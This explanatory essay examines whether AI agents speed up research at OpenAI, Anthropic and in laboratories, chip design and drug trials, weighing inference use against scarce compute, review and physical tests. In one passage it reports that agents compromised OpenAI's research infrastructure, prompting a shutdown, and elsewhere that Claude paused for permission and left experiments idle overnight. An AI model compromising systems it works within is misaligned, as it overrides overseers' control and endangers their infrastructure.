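The number of experiments is the closest measure of trials in these records. It rose as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came into wider use, but OpenAI's computing power also grew considerably. A company that doubles its chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents.

Experiments may also have become smaller on average. Forethought's interviewees said that most of the time in a small experiment goes into coding it. If agents do that coding, researchers will probably run more small experiments, raising the total number even if large runs still have to wait for chips. OpenAI would need to publish the computing power used per experiment to show whether this happened. The company doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with its measures of activity.

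Requests for technical help are better evidence that agents have shortened a wait. When an experiment failed for technical reasons, OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help. Posts in one of the main internal support channels fell during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for such questions saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. As with peer review, the work was all reasoning and the delay came from waiting for a colleague to be free, whereas an agent is available at once.

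Agents have done much less to change who decides which experiments to run. In January, OpenAI's researchers used agents mostly to write code for research and infrastructure. By August they used more tokens for every kind of research work, notably technical help and monitoring, but very few went to high-level planning. Token counts may understate agents' part in planning, because a short plan can determine how a company uses its chips for a month. Interviews at OpenAI, reported by The Rundown AI, give more direct evidence. Interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, came from people. They also said Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

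### How much researchers value the agents

Researchers at OpenAI use about four times as much inference per day as they did in mid-August, measured in dollars at list prices. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds similar growth. In the latest figures, the median grew slightly more slowly, rising 62% between September and October, which implies a doubling about every six weeks. The 90th percentile rose 105% in the same month.

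OpenAI has used more machine reasoning despite a shortage of chips for experiments, but the figures don't show how its demand responds to price. OpenAI lists several possible reasons for the increase, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models and changes in how agents work. If a researcher uses the same number of tokens but switches to a model that costs twice as much per token, their recorded use doubles.

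At $2,400 a day, 250 working days of inference would cost $600,000 at list price. Whether that is worth paying depends on what else the company could do with the money and the chips. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount.

These answers allow a rough estimate of how much agents speed up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

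(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a team that loses 30% of its computing power slows down by about 15%, so agents would have to speed up its research by 17% to compensate. A team that loses 40% of its people slows down by about a quarter, so agents would have to speed up its research by 32%. Both required gains would be 23% if the exponent were 0.59 on computing power and 0.41 on labour.

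A gain of 17% to 32% is far smaller than one might expect from agents that, according to The Rundown AI, ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October. The gain is a rough estimate, because no respondent had to give up chips or colleagues, and people may find it hard to imagine working without tools they use all day. The two medians may also come from different people. But if the answers are accurate, most of the additional machine work either has little value or goes into research that is waiting for something else.

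The respondents were more willing to lose colleagues than computing power. Agents can take over some of a colleague's work, but they can't replace the chips that a training run needs. Agents that make researchers less dependent on each other may therefore increase their reliance on computing power.

### What happened when some chips became available

OpenAI's September report also describes an unplanned test of whether a shortage of chips was holding up experiments. On 20 July, the company shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. Teams did much less reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the outcomes, while they adapted to the restrictions.

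On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model further because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of these chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

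The quick reallocation of Astra's chips suggests that teams working on other models had more experiments to run than chips to run them on. If OpenAI had had spare chips, those teams would have had little reason to wait for Astra's. But the researchers who worked on Astra may have moved to other models and brought their chips with them, which would mean that the other projects had been short of people. OpenAI heard from researchers who found new uses for chips they could no longer use on restricted work, which is consistent with both explanations.

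The figures show that the chips stayed busy, but they don't show how much OpenAI lost by using them differently. A company normally runs its most promising experiments first. If it has to replace some of these with its second choices, it may use almost as many chips but learn much less. The data also cover only reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether OpenAI moved any chips from experiments to inference.

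### Separating AI's contribution from computing power

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

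Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same months without AI assistance. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its judgement.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that this is too high because, if AI makes researchers more productive, the company also has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%.

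The chips matter because progress depends on research compute as well as labour. In the formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast if both inputs become 1.9 times as large, but only 1.42 times as fast if labour alone grows by that much. Part of the increase in labour may come from hiring.

Whether AI should get credit for the extra chips depends on the question. An account of what happened after Anthropic adopted AI agents might include the chips, because the agents gave the company more ideas to test and so made chips more valuable. But the chips must be excluded when asking whether cheap reasoning can speed up research with a fixed supply of experiments. Tadepalli's estimate comes closer to answering this second question, and it implies that a shortage of chips would have prevented much of the acceleration.

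Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research work AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company allocates computing power. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This measure weights tasks by the time people would need to do them, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings.

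Even if the 26% had taken no time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. A larger gain would have to come from AI helping with tasks that people still led, or from more chips and staff. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor proxy for the pace of research.

### From code to users

Software companies don't need a laboratory to test their products, but their users may still get only part of the gain from faster reasoning. Suppose a company measures its developers' output in pull requests, and AI helps them make twice as many. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting.

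Twice as many pull requests wouldn't prove that developers had produced twice as much of value. Developers with a target to meet can split one change into two, and a useless change may stay in place because it causes too little trouble for anyone to reverse it. Reviewing also doubles. Unless reviewers work faster or spend more of their day on it, each change gets half as much attention or waits longer.

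Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally more releases. If a company writes twice as much code but releases only 25% more versions, it writes 1.6 times as much code per release as before.

A bottleneck in review or testing could cause such a gap. Developers might also be using AI to add minor features or tidy up old code, which creates activity but gives them no reason to release a new version. Some of the work may belong to projects that haven't reached a release yet, in which case the gap will narrow later.

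Software downloads depend on users as well as developers. If users want about as many programs as before, additional releases mostly compete for the same downloads, and improvements in coding or review would not remove that limit. Similarly, a laboratory could produce more results than other scientists have time to read or use.

Fixed proportions between coding and other work would also limit how much code people write. In a discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, a commenter considered people who split their time equally between coding and other tasks. If every project needs fixed amounts of both, reducing coding time to zero would let them complete only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. A larger increase would mean that they were writing more code per project, some of which might be of little use.

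METR (2026) tried to separate these effects by asking 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, about value instead of speed. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. The gain in speed looks large because building the dashboard by hand would have taken a long time, but they might never have built it by hand because it wasn't worth that much work. If a dashboard would have taken 20 hours but is worth only two hours of a researcher's time, counting 20 hours saved exaggerates its value tenfold.

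Cheap reasoning still makes the dashboard worth having and gives researchers a reason to buy more inference. People start with the most valuable uses and add less valuable ones as the work gets easier. This pattern would explain how OpenAI's researchers can greatly increase their use of agents while the agents' estimated effect on progress stays modest.

### Cheap ideas and slow tests

Laboratory scientists have to wait for physical trials as well as for human attention. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made hypotheses and candidate solutions cheap to produce. Testing them is still slow and expensive because it depends on physical experiments and institutions, and Google DeepMind thinks the gap between producing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields. Many scientists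 already struggle to get enough time at experimental facilities, and laboratory automation suits only some of their work.

Research can get much faster even as its bottleneck moves to a later stage. Suppose a laboratory spends eight weeks on reasoning and four on a trial. If reasoning becomes ten times faster, each cycle shrinks from 12 weeks to 4.8, and the trial now takes up most of it. A scientist there would correctly say that the bottleneck had moved to the trial, even though the laboratory was now running two and a half times as many trials a year.

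Asking scientists whether their bottleneck has moved would also miss many whose work depends on slow trials. In the earlier example with three weeks of reasoning and nine of fabrication, fabrication was already the bottleneck before AI sped up the reasoning. An engineer on that team could answer that the bottleneck hadn't moved, but this wouldn't mean that the team doesn't have to wait for experiments.

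A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a laboratory can test 50 hypotheses a year and used to think of 60, so its backlog grew by ten a year. With AI it thinks of 200 but still tests 50, so the backlog grows by 150. The laboratory makes faster progress only if the 50 it now chooses are better than the ones it would have chosen before. Keeping untested ideas takes almost no resources, and most of them may not be worth testing.

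A backlog of untested hypotheses reduces a laboratory's demand for reasoning to generate more of them, but increases its demand for reasoning to rank them or design a more informative experiment.

"Downstream" work also includes checking what AI produces, which involves no equipment or experiments. If AI cuts a ten-hour analysis to one hour but the scientist then needs four hours to check it, the whole task becomes only twice as fast. Checking now takes up most of the time and has become the bottleneck.

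Co-Scientist is an AI agent from Google DeepMind that proposes and ranks hypotheses. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on it, says one invented claim on the tenth page of an AI system's output can invalidate everything. Finding that claim may take a scientist with deep expertise, which makes experts' time scarce and limits how far a laboratory can expand its use of AI by hiring people who know less.

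Scientists can probably report accurately what they are waiting for. A biologist knows whether the next experiment is waiting for a microscope, a reviewer or a free afternoon, but would find it much harder to judge how fast the project would have gone without AI. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the survey framed them poorly. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer questions of this kind accurately.

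An experiment could test whether scientists are right about their bottleneck. A funder could give some laboratories extra instrument time and others extra inference of equal cost, then compare their results a year later. If the laboratories with more instrument time achieved more, additional money would be better spent on physical trials. Whitfill and Wu's planned experiments with different computing budgets would be a similar test for AI research.

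### Two examples from Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind has an interest in presenting its agents' ideas as good enough to deserve more laboratory time, but its examples suggest that some are. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates from the literature, and Co-Scientist, one of DeepMind's agents, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

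Five drugs are too few to establish how much better the system is at choosing, but the example shows how reasoning can make a fixed number of tests more productive. If the laboratory could have tested only two drugs, choosing better would have helped more than having another idea.

The company's other main example involves José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. Penadés then described the problem to Co-Scientist without giving it the team's unpublished answer. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched what the team had found.

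Google DeepMind thinks an early suggestion like this would have saved the team years. That is plausible, because the team could have tested the right explanation sooner. But Penadés could recognise the first hypothesis as correct only because the team had already done the experiments. A laboratory starting from the same five suggestions would still have to find out which, if any, was true. The time saved would depend on how much of the decade the team had worked on ideas that failed, which is not in the account.

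*Conjecture Machines* predicts that laboratories will spend more in total on agents because the agents will take on longer and more complex tasks, even though the cost of a given level of AI capability is falling fast. Spending could then rise even if demand for existing uses responded weakly to price. The prediction doesn't include an estimate of how much laboratories would spend if experiments remained scarce.

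### Mathematics has a queue too

Mathematics is a useful comparison because nobody has to grow cells or fabricate a wafer to test a proof. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and in October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by the model, covering 372 groups of results. DeBardeleben reports that an average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial OpenAI product.

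Mathematicians can't absorb 722 manuscripts at that speed. If a careful review took 20 hours per manuscript, reviewing them all would take one person more than 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Many specialists could share the reviews, but some manuscripts may have only a few qualified readers, who also have other work.

The manuscripts still needed checking after their release. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that relied on it. It revised 14 others the same day and made further corrections later that month, according to The Rundown AI.

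Computers can do much of this checking. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. Once Lean accepts a proof, referees don't need to search it for sign errors. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they care about. They also have to understand the result well enough to use it, which can take much longer than checking that it is true.

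Thang Luong, who led development of Google DeepMind's mathematical agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge in February 2026. One part of the system writes proofs, and another checks them in ordinary language and sends errors back for correction. Luong thinks automated checking will have to combine ordinary-language checks with formal languages such as Lean.

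Results that need almost no interpretation barely have to wait. The public table of record networks that DeBardeleben describes is for the degree-diameter problem. The goal is to find the largest number of points a network can have when each point has at most a given number of links and any two points are at most a given number of steps apart. A computer can check a proposed record by counting the links and steps.

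The table has 126 entries, one for each combination of the two limits. In 2026, contributors set 192 new records across 80 of these entries, an average of 2.4 per changed entry, so some records lasted only months. Nobody had to understand why a network was so large before accepting it or trying to improve on it, which may explain why this field could move so fast.

The 722 manuscripts are different because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true and what else they can prove with it. Their downstream bottleneck is reading, checking and understanding proofs. More inference can relieve part of it, since AI can translate proofs into Lean, shorten them or explain them. A mathematician with a backlog of unread proofs may therefore have good reason to buy more inference, but a biologist may first need another incubator to test the hypotheses already waiting.

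## Case reports from laboratories, chip fabrication and drug trials

Whether another incubator would help that biologist depends on how much of each loop the samples spend in an incubator. In a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which sells laboratory automation, a typical reaction took 20 hours, but even the fastest loops took about three weeks.

### Protein recipes from a robotic laboratory

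In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and various chemicals. OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed the mixtures, and Ginkgo's robots prepared them in plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times each. The robots measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture had produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

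| Round | Plates | Mixtures tested | How the team chose among GPT-5's designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Scores from another AI model |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Scores from another AI model |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Scores from another AI model |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | At random |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | At random |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Scores for GPT-5's reasoning, using experts' criteria |

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Another team reported the $698, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the two laboratories.

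The six rounds took six months. The last three took two months, or about 20 days each, so the 20-hour reaction took up only about 4% of each of those rounds. Much of the remaining time probably went on preparing reagents, running dozens of plates through shared machines and fixing problems. Early results for identical mixtures varied by more than 40%, and Ginkgo's staff had to reformulate several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately.

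The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after several simultaneous changes. Ginkgo had switched to a different DNA template and improved its bacterial extract. The team had also given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed results and the paper describing the $698 recipe. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from reasoning. GPT-5 had shown some useful judgement before it saw the paper, suggesting several ingredients that were important to the $698 recipe, including ribose and potassium phosphate. But the project didn't compare GPT-5 with a conventional optimisation program designing the same number of plates.

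Scoring the designs didn't clearly help. Some of the best mixtures came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and the cost per gram kept falling in the two rounds when the team chose designs at random. Each reaction used only 20 microlitres, so testing a doubtful idea cost little. In this project, AI led to many more trials and did little to reduce the need for them.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that its results cover one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols. Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins and made six in amounts that a standard laboratory test could detect.

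### Getting more from each attempt

Bad guesses waste more effort when someone has to load each sample into a furnace by hand. Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University grows semiconductor films a single layer thick by chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react in a hot furnace and deposit a solid film. Published recipes often depend on one laboratory's equipment and habits, so students adjust the conditions and try again. Wang told 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, that students often say a material needs a few more months.

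Schmidgall (2026) reports in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* that Google's Co-Scientist agent, using the Gemini 3 Deep Think model, chose the conditions instead. It adapted recipes to the group's equipment in minutes. Films of molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide each grew on the first attempt.

The furnace was no faster, so any time saved came from avoiding failed runs. The amount of time saved is uncertain. Wang describes months of trial and error, while TechFeed reports that recipe development fell from days to minutes, which may not include failed attempts at growth. Nobody tried to grow the same three films without AI for comparison.

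The crystals the group grew in this fast mode were also smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes, according to TechFeed, and Schmidgall doesn't know whether the recipes would work in other laboratories. A group that needs large, uniform crystals may still have to spend weeks improving a recipe that worked the first time.

Co-Scientist had more difficulty with a less familiar problem. Google wanted a safer way to make an MXene, one of a family of layered materials that chemists usually produce by hazardous etching. After 25 rounds of human feedback, the process yielded a layered material with important similarities to the target, but the researchers haven't yet confirmed its atomic structure. For the three semiconductors, the model could use a large literature of earlier attempts by other laboratories, which may partly explain why reasoning could replace Wang's trials.

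Protein design offers a clearer measure of how reasoning can improve trials. A useful designed protein often has to bind to a particular target, and laboratories make many designs to find one that does. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 22% to 35% of Claude's designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Typical rates are also a weaker comparison than another method's results on the same targets.

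If the improvement is real, its main benefit is making a second round less likely. Suppose a laboratory tests ten designs side by side and their chances of success are independent. Raising each design's chance of success from 12.5% to 28% cuts the chance that all ten fail from about 26% to about 4%. The first round takes as long either way, so a laboratory that would have succeeded anyway saves materials but no time.

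More reasoning can also produce candidates that nobody knows how to make. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched for new electrical insulators that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. The models found an average of 1.3 to 4.0 materials per run that passed checks by computer simulation, but only one of all these materials had a plausible synthesis route. The company is trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory, and more searches would mostly add to the backlog. It would probably gain more from using inference to work out how to synthesise the candidates it already has.

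### Experiments that run overnight

Much of the time in a laboratory goes into setting up and watching instruments. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* describes a shared way for AI agents to find, read and control laboratory equipment. Anthropic reports that the standard cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The company has a commercial interest in this result because laboratories that adopt the standard may use its models.

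At the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Virginie Ruetten used the standard to control a microscope that had required seven programs from different vendors. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, which summarises the partners' reports, researchers had to start these programs in a fixed order, and adding a camera took several days but now takes minutes. Ruetten studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress, so better software can start an imaging session sooner but can't shorten the sleep being studied.

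Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the software to connect a robotic arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader in about eight hours, a job that usually takes a vendor several weeks. They then ran experiments measuring how a response changed with the dose of a substance, about three times as fast as before. In the first run, the highest dose was too strong for the measurement to be informative. An AI agent discarded the plate and repeated the test with half the maximum dose. A person could easily have made the same correction, but might not have seen the result until the next morning.

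The standard's most impressive result came from QuEra, which builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms. The lasers sometimes drift from their required frequency. Four specialists had spent several months writing a recovery program that worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. Instances of Claude then proposed changes, wrote them into the program, tested them on the laser and read the results, repeating this cycle hundreds of times in one night. The final program usually took about six seconds and succeeded in 695 of 700 tests.

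In a second task, Claude ran 363 experiments in 16 hours to make the laser steadier, an average of one every 2.6 minutes. By the measure it was optimising, it cut the remaining error to a tenth of what a specialist had achieved. The laser is unusually well suited to this method because each test takes seconds, has a clear score and leaves the equipment ready for the next one. An agent running experiments on mice or battery ageing would wait much longer for each result.

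QuEra's recovery program took one night of heavy inference to develop, but the finished program runs without an AI model. As noze points out, the other pilot projects also used agents to produce fixed programs or reusable instructions. Demand for inference in such laboratories will depend on how often new problems arise, so a laboratory could run far more experiments without buying much more inference.

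Claude also had practical limits in these projects. It couldn't diagnose faults in QuEra's hardware, and it sometimes stopped to ask for permission before a slightly risky action, which left experiments idle all night. At the drug company Genentech, when bubbles appeared in a protein sample, it tried the same well again and made more. Once the researchers explained the cause, it moved to a clean well and stirred less.

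An agent can save a scientist's time even when the experiment takes as long as ever. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026), an agent planned and ran electrical measurements at very low temperatures. Its longest campaign lasted six days, and at the end it analysed the data and wrote a report. The agent could work through nights and weekends, but it couldn't make the instruments or the sample respond faster. A physicist with one cryogenic instrument may therefore get only modestly more results, but much more time for other work.

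The largest speedup comes from the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and test new materials. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that it runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. This figure isn't comparable with Carnegie Mellon's factor of three, which compares one kind of experiment before and after automation. Part of the factor of 100 may come from testing samples in parallel, which does little to shorten the wait for each result.

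The A-Lab stops when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student may have to log in remotely to fix it. Even if such breakdowns halved its output, it would still be 50 times as fast as a person. Errors in interpretation are more serious. In 2023, a paper in *Nature* reported that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. If the robots make a hundred samples a day but people need a week to identify ten of them, most of the extra samples join a backlog.

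Spills matter much less for a powder that the robots can make again than for a patient's only biopsy. With a unique sample, a laboratory has good reason to spend more on planning and to have a person approve each step, even if the machines sit idle. For animal experiments, Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months and that some diseases appear only after the animals have aged. A second robot would let the laboratory handle more mice without shortening the time they take to age.

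### Chips and the purchase of computation

Chip companies were buying computation to avoid slow trials long before they had AI agents. According to EmbeddedRelated, a serious fault adds three to six months of fabrication, packaging and testing, and a new tape-out may cost tens of millions of dollars. If a repeat costs $30 million, a check that reduces the chance of needing one by one percentage point is worth $300,000, before counting the cost of the delay.

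Engineers therefore test a model of the circuit in software. They give it inputs, calculate the chip's output and compare that with the correct output. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years, so engineers can't try them all. Instead, they choose inputs that seem likely to expose faults. For some parts of a chip they use formal verification, which proves mathematically that the circuit gives the right answer for every input.

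Without these methods, engineers would have to find their mistakes in finished chips. Suppose a design contains 500 faults and each fabrication run exposes 20 of them, perhaps because some faults stop the chip before it reaches the parts that contain others. Finding them all would take 25 runs, or almost nine years at 18 weeks per run. If simulation finds 480 of the faults in advance, engineers need only one run to expose the last 20 and another to confirm the repairs.

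Simulating a chip can also be slow. A simulator that runs a million times slower than the chip needs eleven and a half days to reproduce one second of its operation. Some faults appear only after long use or under rare combinations of conditions, so engineers may not find them until the real chip arrives. The chip takes months to make, but it can then run more tests in a minute than the simulator could run in a year. Drug trials don't speed up in this way once the drug has been made, because patients take as long to respond to a new drug as to any other treatment.

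Chip simulations are also unusually reliable. Factories measure transistors on earlier wafers and give their customers software models based on the results. Designers then mostly use standard components that these models describe well, whereas biologists can't restrict a patient's body to standard components. Much of the accuracy of today's chip simulations therefore comes from earlier physical trials, and a factory that introduces a new material or process has to make more test wafers before anyone can simulate it properly.

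Despite all this checking, only 5% of respondents to the Siemens EDA survey reported a chip that was right the first time, a smaller share than in 2024. Siemens EDA sells verification software, so it benefits if chip companies worry about these figures. The decline may reflect more complicated designs, and the figures don't measure how many runs each chip would have needed without simulation. Still, cheaper reasoning has not yet made failed runs rare. Chip companies will have a reason to keep paying for checks as long as a failed run delays them by months.

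### Drugs, patients and regulators

AI has shortened the beginning of drug development much more than the end. Blekhman notes that Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, took hours to review literature, refine hypotheses and interpret data, work that would typically take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. But Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a new molecule is only the start of testing that can last a decade.

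After testing a drug in cells and animals, companies run several stages of trials in people. The speed of these trials depends on biology in some parts and on institutions in others.

| Part of a clinical trial | Main cause of the wait | How people could shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Ethics reviews and contracts | Faster decisions and standard contracts | Time to judge the risks |
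| Recruitment | Finding eligible patients who agree to take part | More hospitals and better matching | A small pool of patients for rare diseases |
| Treatment and follow-up | The speed of the disease and the drug | More patients, or earlier signs of benefit | Late relapses and side effects |
| Regulatory review | Staff, procedures and missing information | More reviewers and earlier access to data | Time to check the evidence |

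Trials can easily recruit at many hospitals in parallel if there are enough patients. A trial that needs 1,000 people and recruits one a month at each of 50 hospitals takes 20 months to fill, or ten months with 100 hospitals. But the additional hospitals need staff and equipment, and they may already be recruiting the same patients for other trials. AI could help by searching medical records for people who qualify. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to have limited effect where people distrust medical research or live far from a trial site.

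They also worry that personalised medicine will divide patients into smaller groups and make trials harder to fill. That depends on who benefits from the drug. If only one patient in ten benefits, the average effect in a trial open to everyone is a tenth of the effect in those who benefit. By the square rule for trial size, that trial needs about 100 times as many patients as one restricted to those who benefit. The restricted trial recruits from a tenth of the pool but needs only a hundredth of the patients, so it fills ten times as fast. If the drug helped everyone equally, the same restriction would make recruitment take ten times as long. AI could therefore save years if it correctly identifies who will benefit, but would add years if it is wrong.

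A very effective drug still needs a fairly large trial to establish its safety. If none of 3,000 patients has a given side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A trial of 100 patients might be enough to prove that the drug works, but if none of them had the side effect, researchers could conclude with the same confidence only that it affects fewer than about 3% of patients. Regulators can accept more uncertainty for a fatal disease with no treatment, but that would be a change of rules, and patients would bear the additional risk.

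Enrolling more patients can also shorten follow-up, but only to a point. Suppose a heart trial must record 200 heart attacks, and 5% of patients have one each year. The trial would take about two years with 2,000 patients and about six months with 8,000. But if the drug takes a year to change patients' arteries, the larger trial will finish before the benefit appears. It will also miss any side effect that takes several years to develop.

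Trials can finish sooner by using a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Researchers might measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. But the measurement can improve without the patient getting better. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. In a large trial, patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

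A surrogate endpoint does not predict survival just because a regulator accepts it. Showing that it does usually requires completed trials that measured both. AI might find better surrogates by comparing many measurements in old trial data, which would be a valuable use of reasoning because every later trial that used them could finish earlier. The evidence for a surrogate would be weaker for a drug that works in a new way, because the surrogate and survival may be related differently.

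Speeding up regulatory review would save less time. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it, and on a priority application within six. Halving a ten-month review would save five months, or about 4% of a ten-year development programme. That would matter a great deal to people waiting for a treatment, but it would barely change the pace of research.

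Tomašev and colleagues argue against replacing trials with AI analysis of the medical records of people who have already taken a drug, because such records show correlations, which can mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, those who take it may die more often even though it helps them. Researchers can adjust for illnesses that appear in the records, but not for whatever the doctor noticed and never wrote down. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets the drug. Records can still help researchers decide which trials to run.

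### Speeding up and sharing out physical trials

Engineers have greatly reduced the cost of some physical tests. Tomašev and colleagues point to genome sequencing, which has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Drug development has become more expensive. Sequencing machines could process more DNA at once, whereas drug companies have to recruit patients one by one and show an improvement over a growing list of existing treatments.

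Capable, a startup in San Francisco, says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman attributes this speed to reorganising the laboratory rather than to AI. According to Blekhman, the company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby, and only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs.

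That conclusion is a little too strong, because a 24-hour loop also requires the next drug to be designed quickly. But Capable's approach shows that part of the usual delay was only time spent waiting for permission or staff. The figure comes from the company itself, and a result within a day can reveal only fast effects. A one-day test in a mouse might show how much of a drug reaches the blood, but not whether the drug slows a disease that develops over months.

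Funding decisions also delay research. Blekhman puts the time from a successful grant application to the award at 12 to 18 months. Funders could decide faster without any new technology. AI could help them read proposals, but it also makes proposals easier to write. If applications triple and reviewers become only twice as fast, the queue will grow.

Automation may also make each trial cheaper. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, describes a shift in research spending from 95% on people, space and equipment to 90% on reagents. According to the summary, this yields ten times more data per dollar. Ginkgo sells this service, so the figure needs confirmation from customers who have compared the service with their previous costs.

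The two percentages imply a larger gain. If reagents used to account for $5 of a $100 experiment and now account for 90% of the total, the experiment costs $5.56, which is 18 times cheaper. The difference might come from Ginkgo's profit, more expensive reagents or rounding. With reagents at 90% of the total, further automation could reduce the cost by at most another 10%. Cheaper reagents would save much more, which may be why Ginkgo and OpenAI began with a project to make one of them cheaper.

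Cheaper trials justify less reasoning about each one. But Ginkgo's robots can run thousands of tests in a round, which produces a large amount of data for a model to analyse. The laboratory could therefore buy more reasoning in total even if it spent less on reasoning about each test.

Some instruments will stay scarce no matter how well engineers automate them. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, took years to build and serves physicists from around the world. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose markets in which human researchers and AI agents negotiate for access to such resources. An agent would need to estimate whether a hypothesis was worth the cost of testing and compare it with the alternatives.

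Suppose a microscope is available for 100 days a year and scientists propose 300 one-day projects, of which 100 are worth 3 units each and 200 are worth 1 unit each. If the microscope's owner accepts proposals in the order they arrive, the average project will be worth about 1.67 units. If bidding selects exactly the best 100, each will be worth 3 units, and the microscope will produce 1.8 times as much value in the same 100 days.

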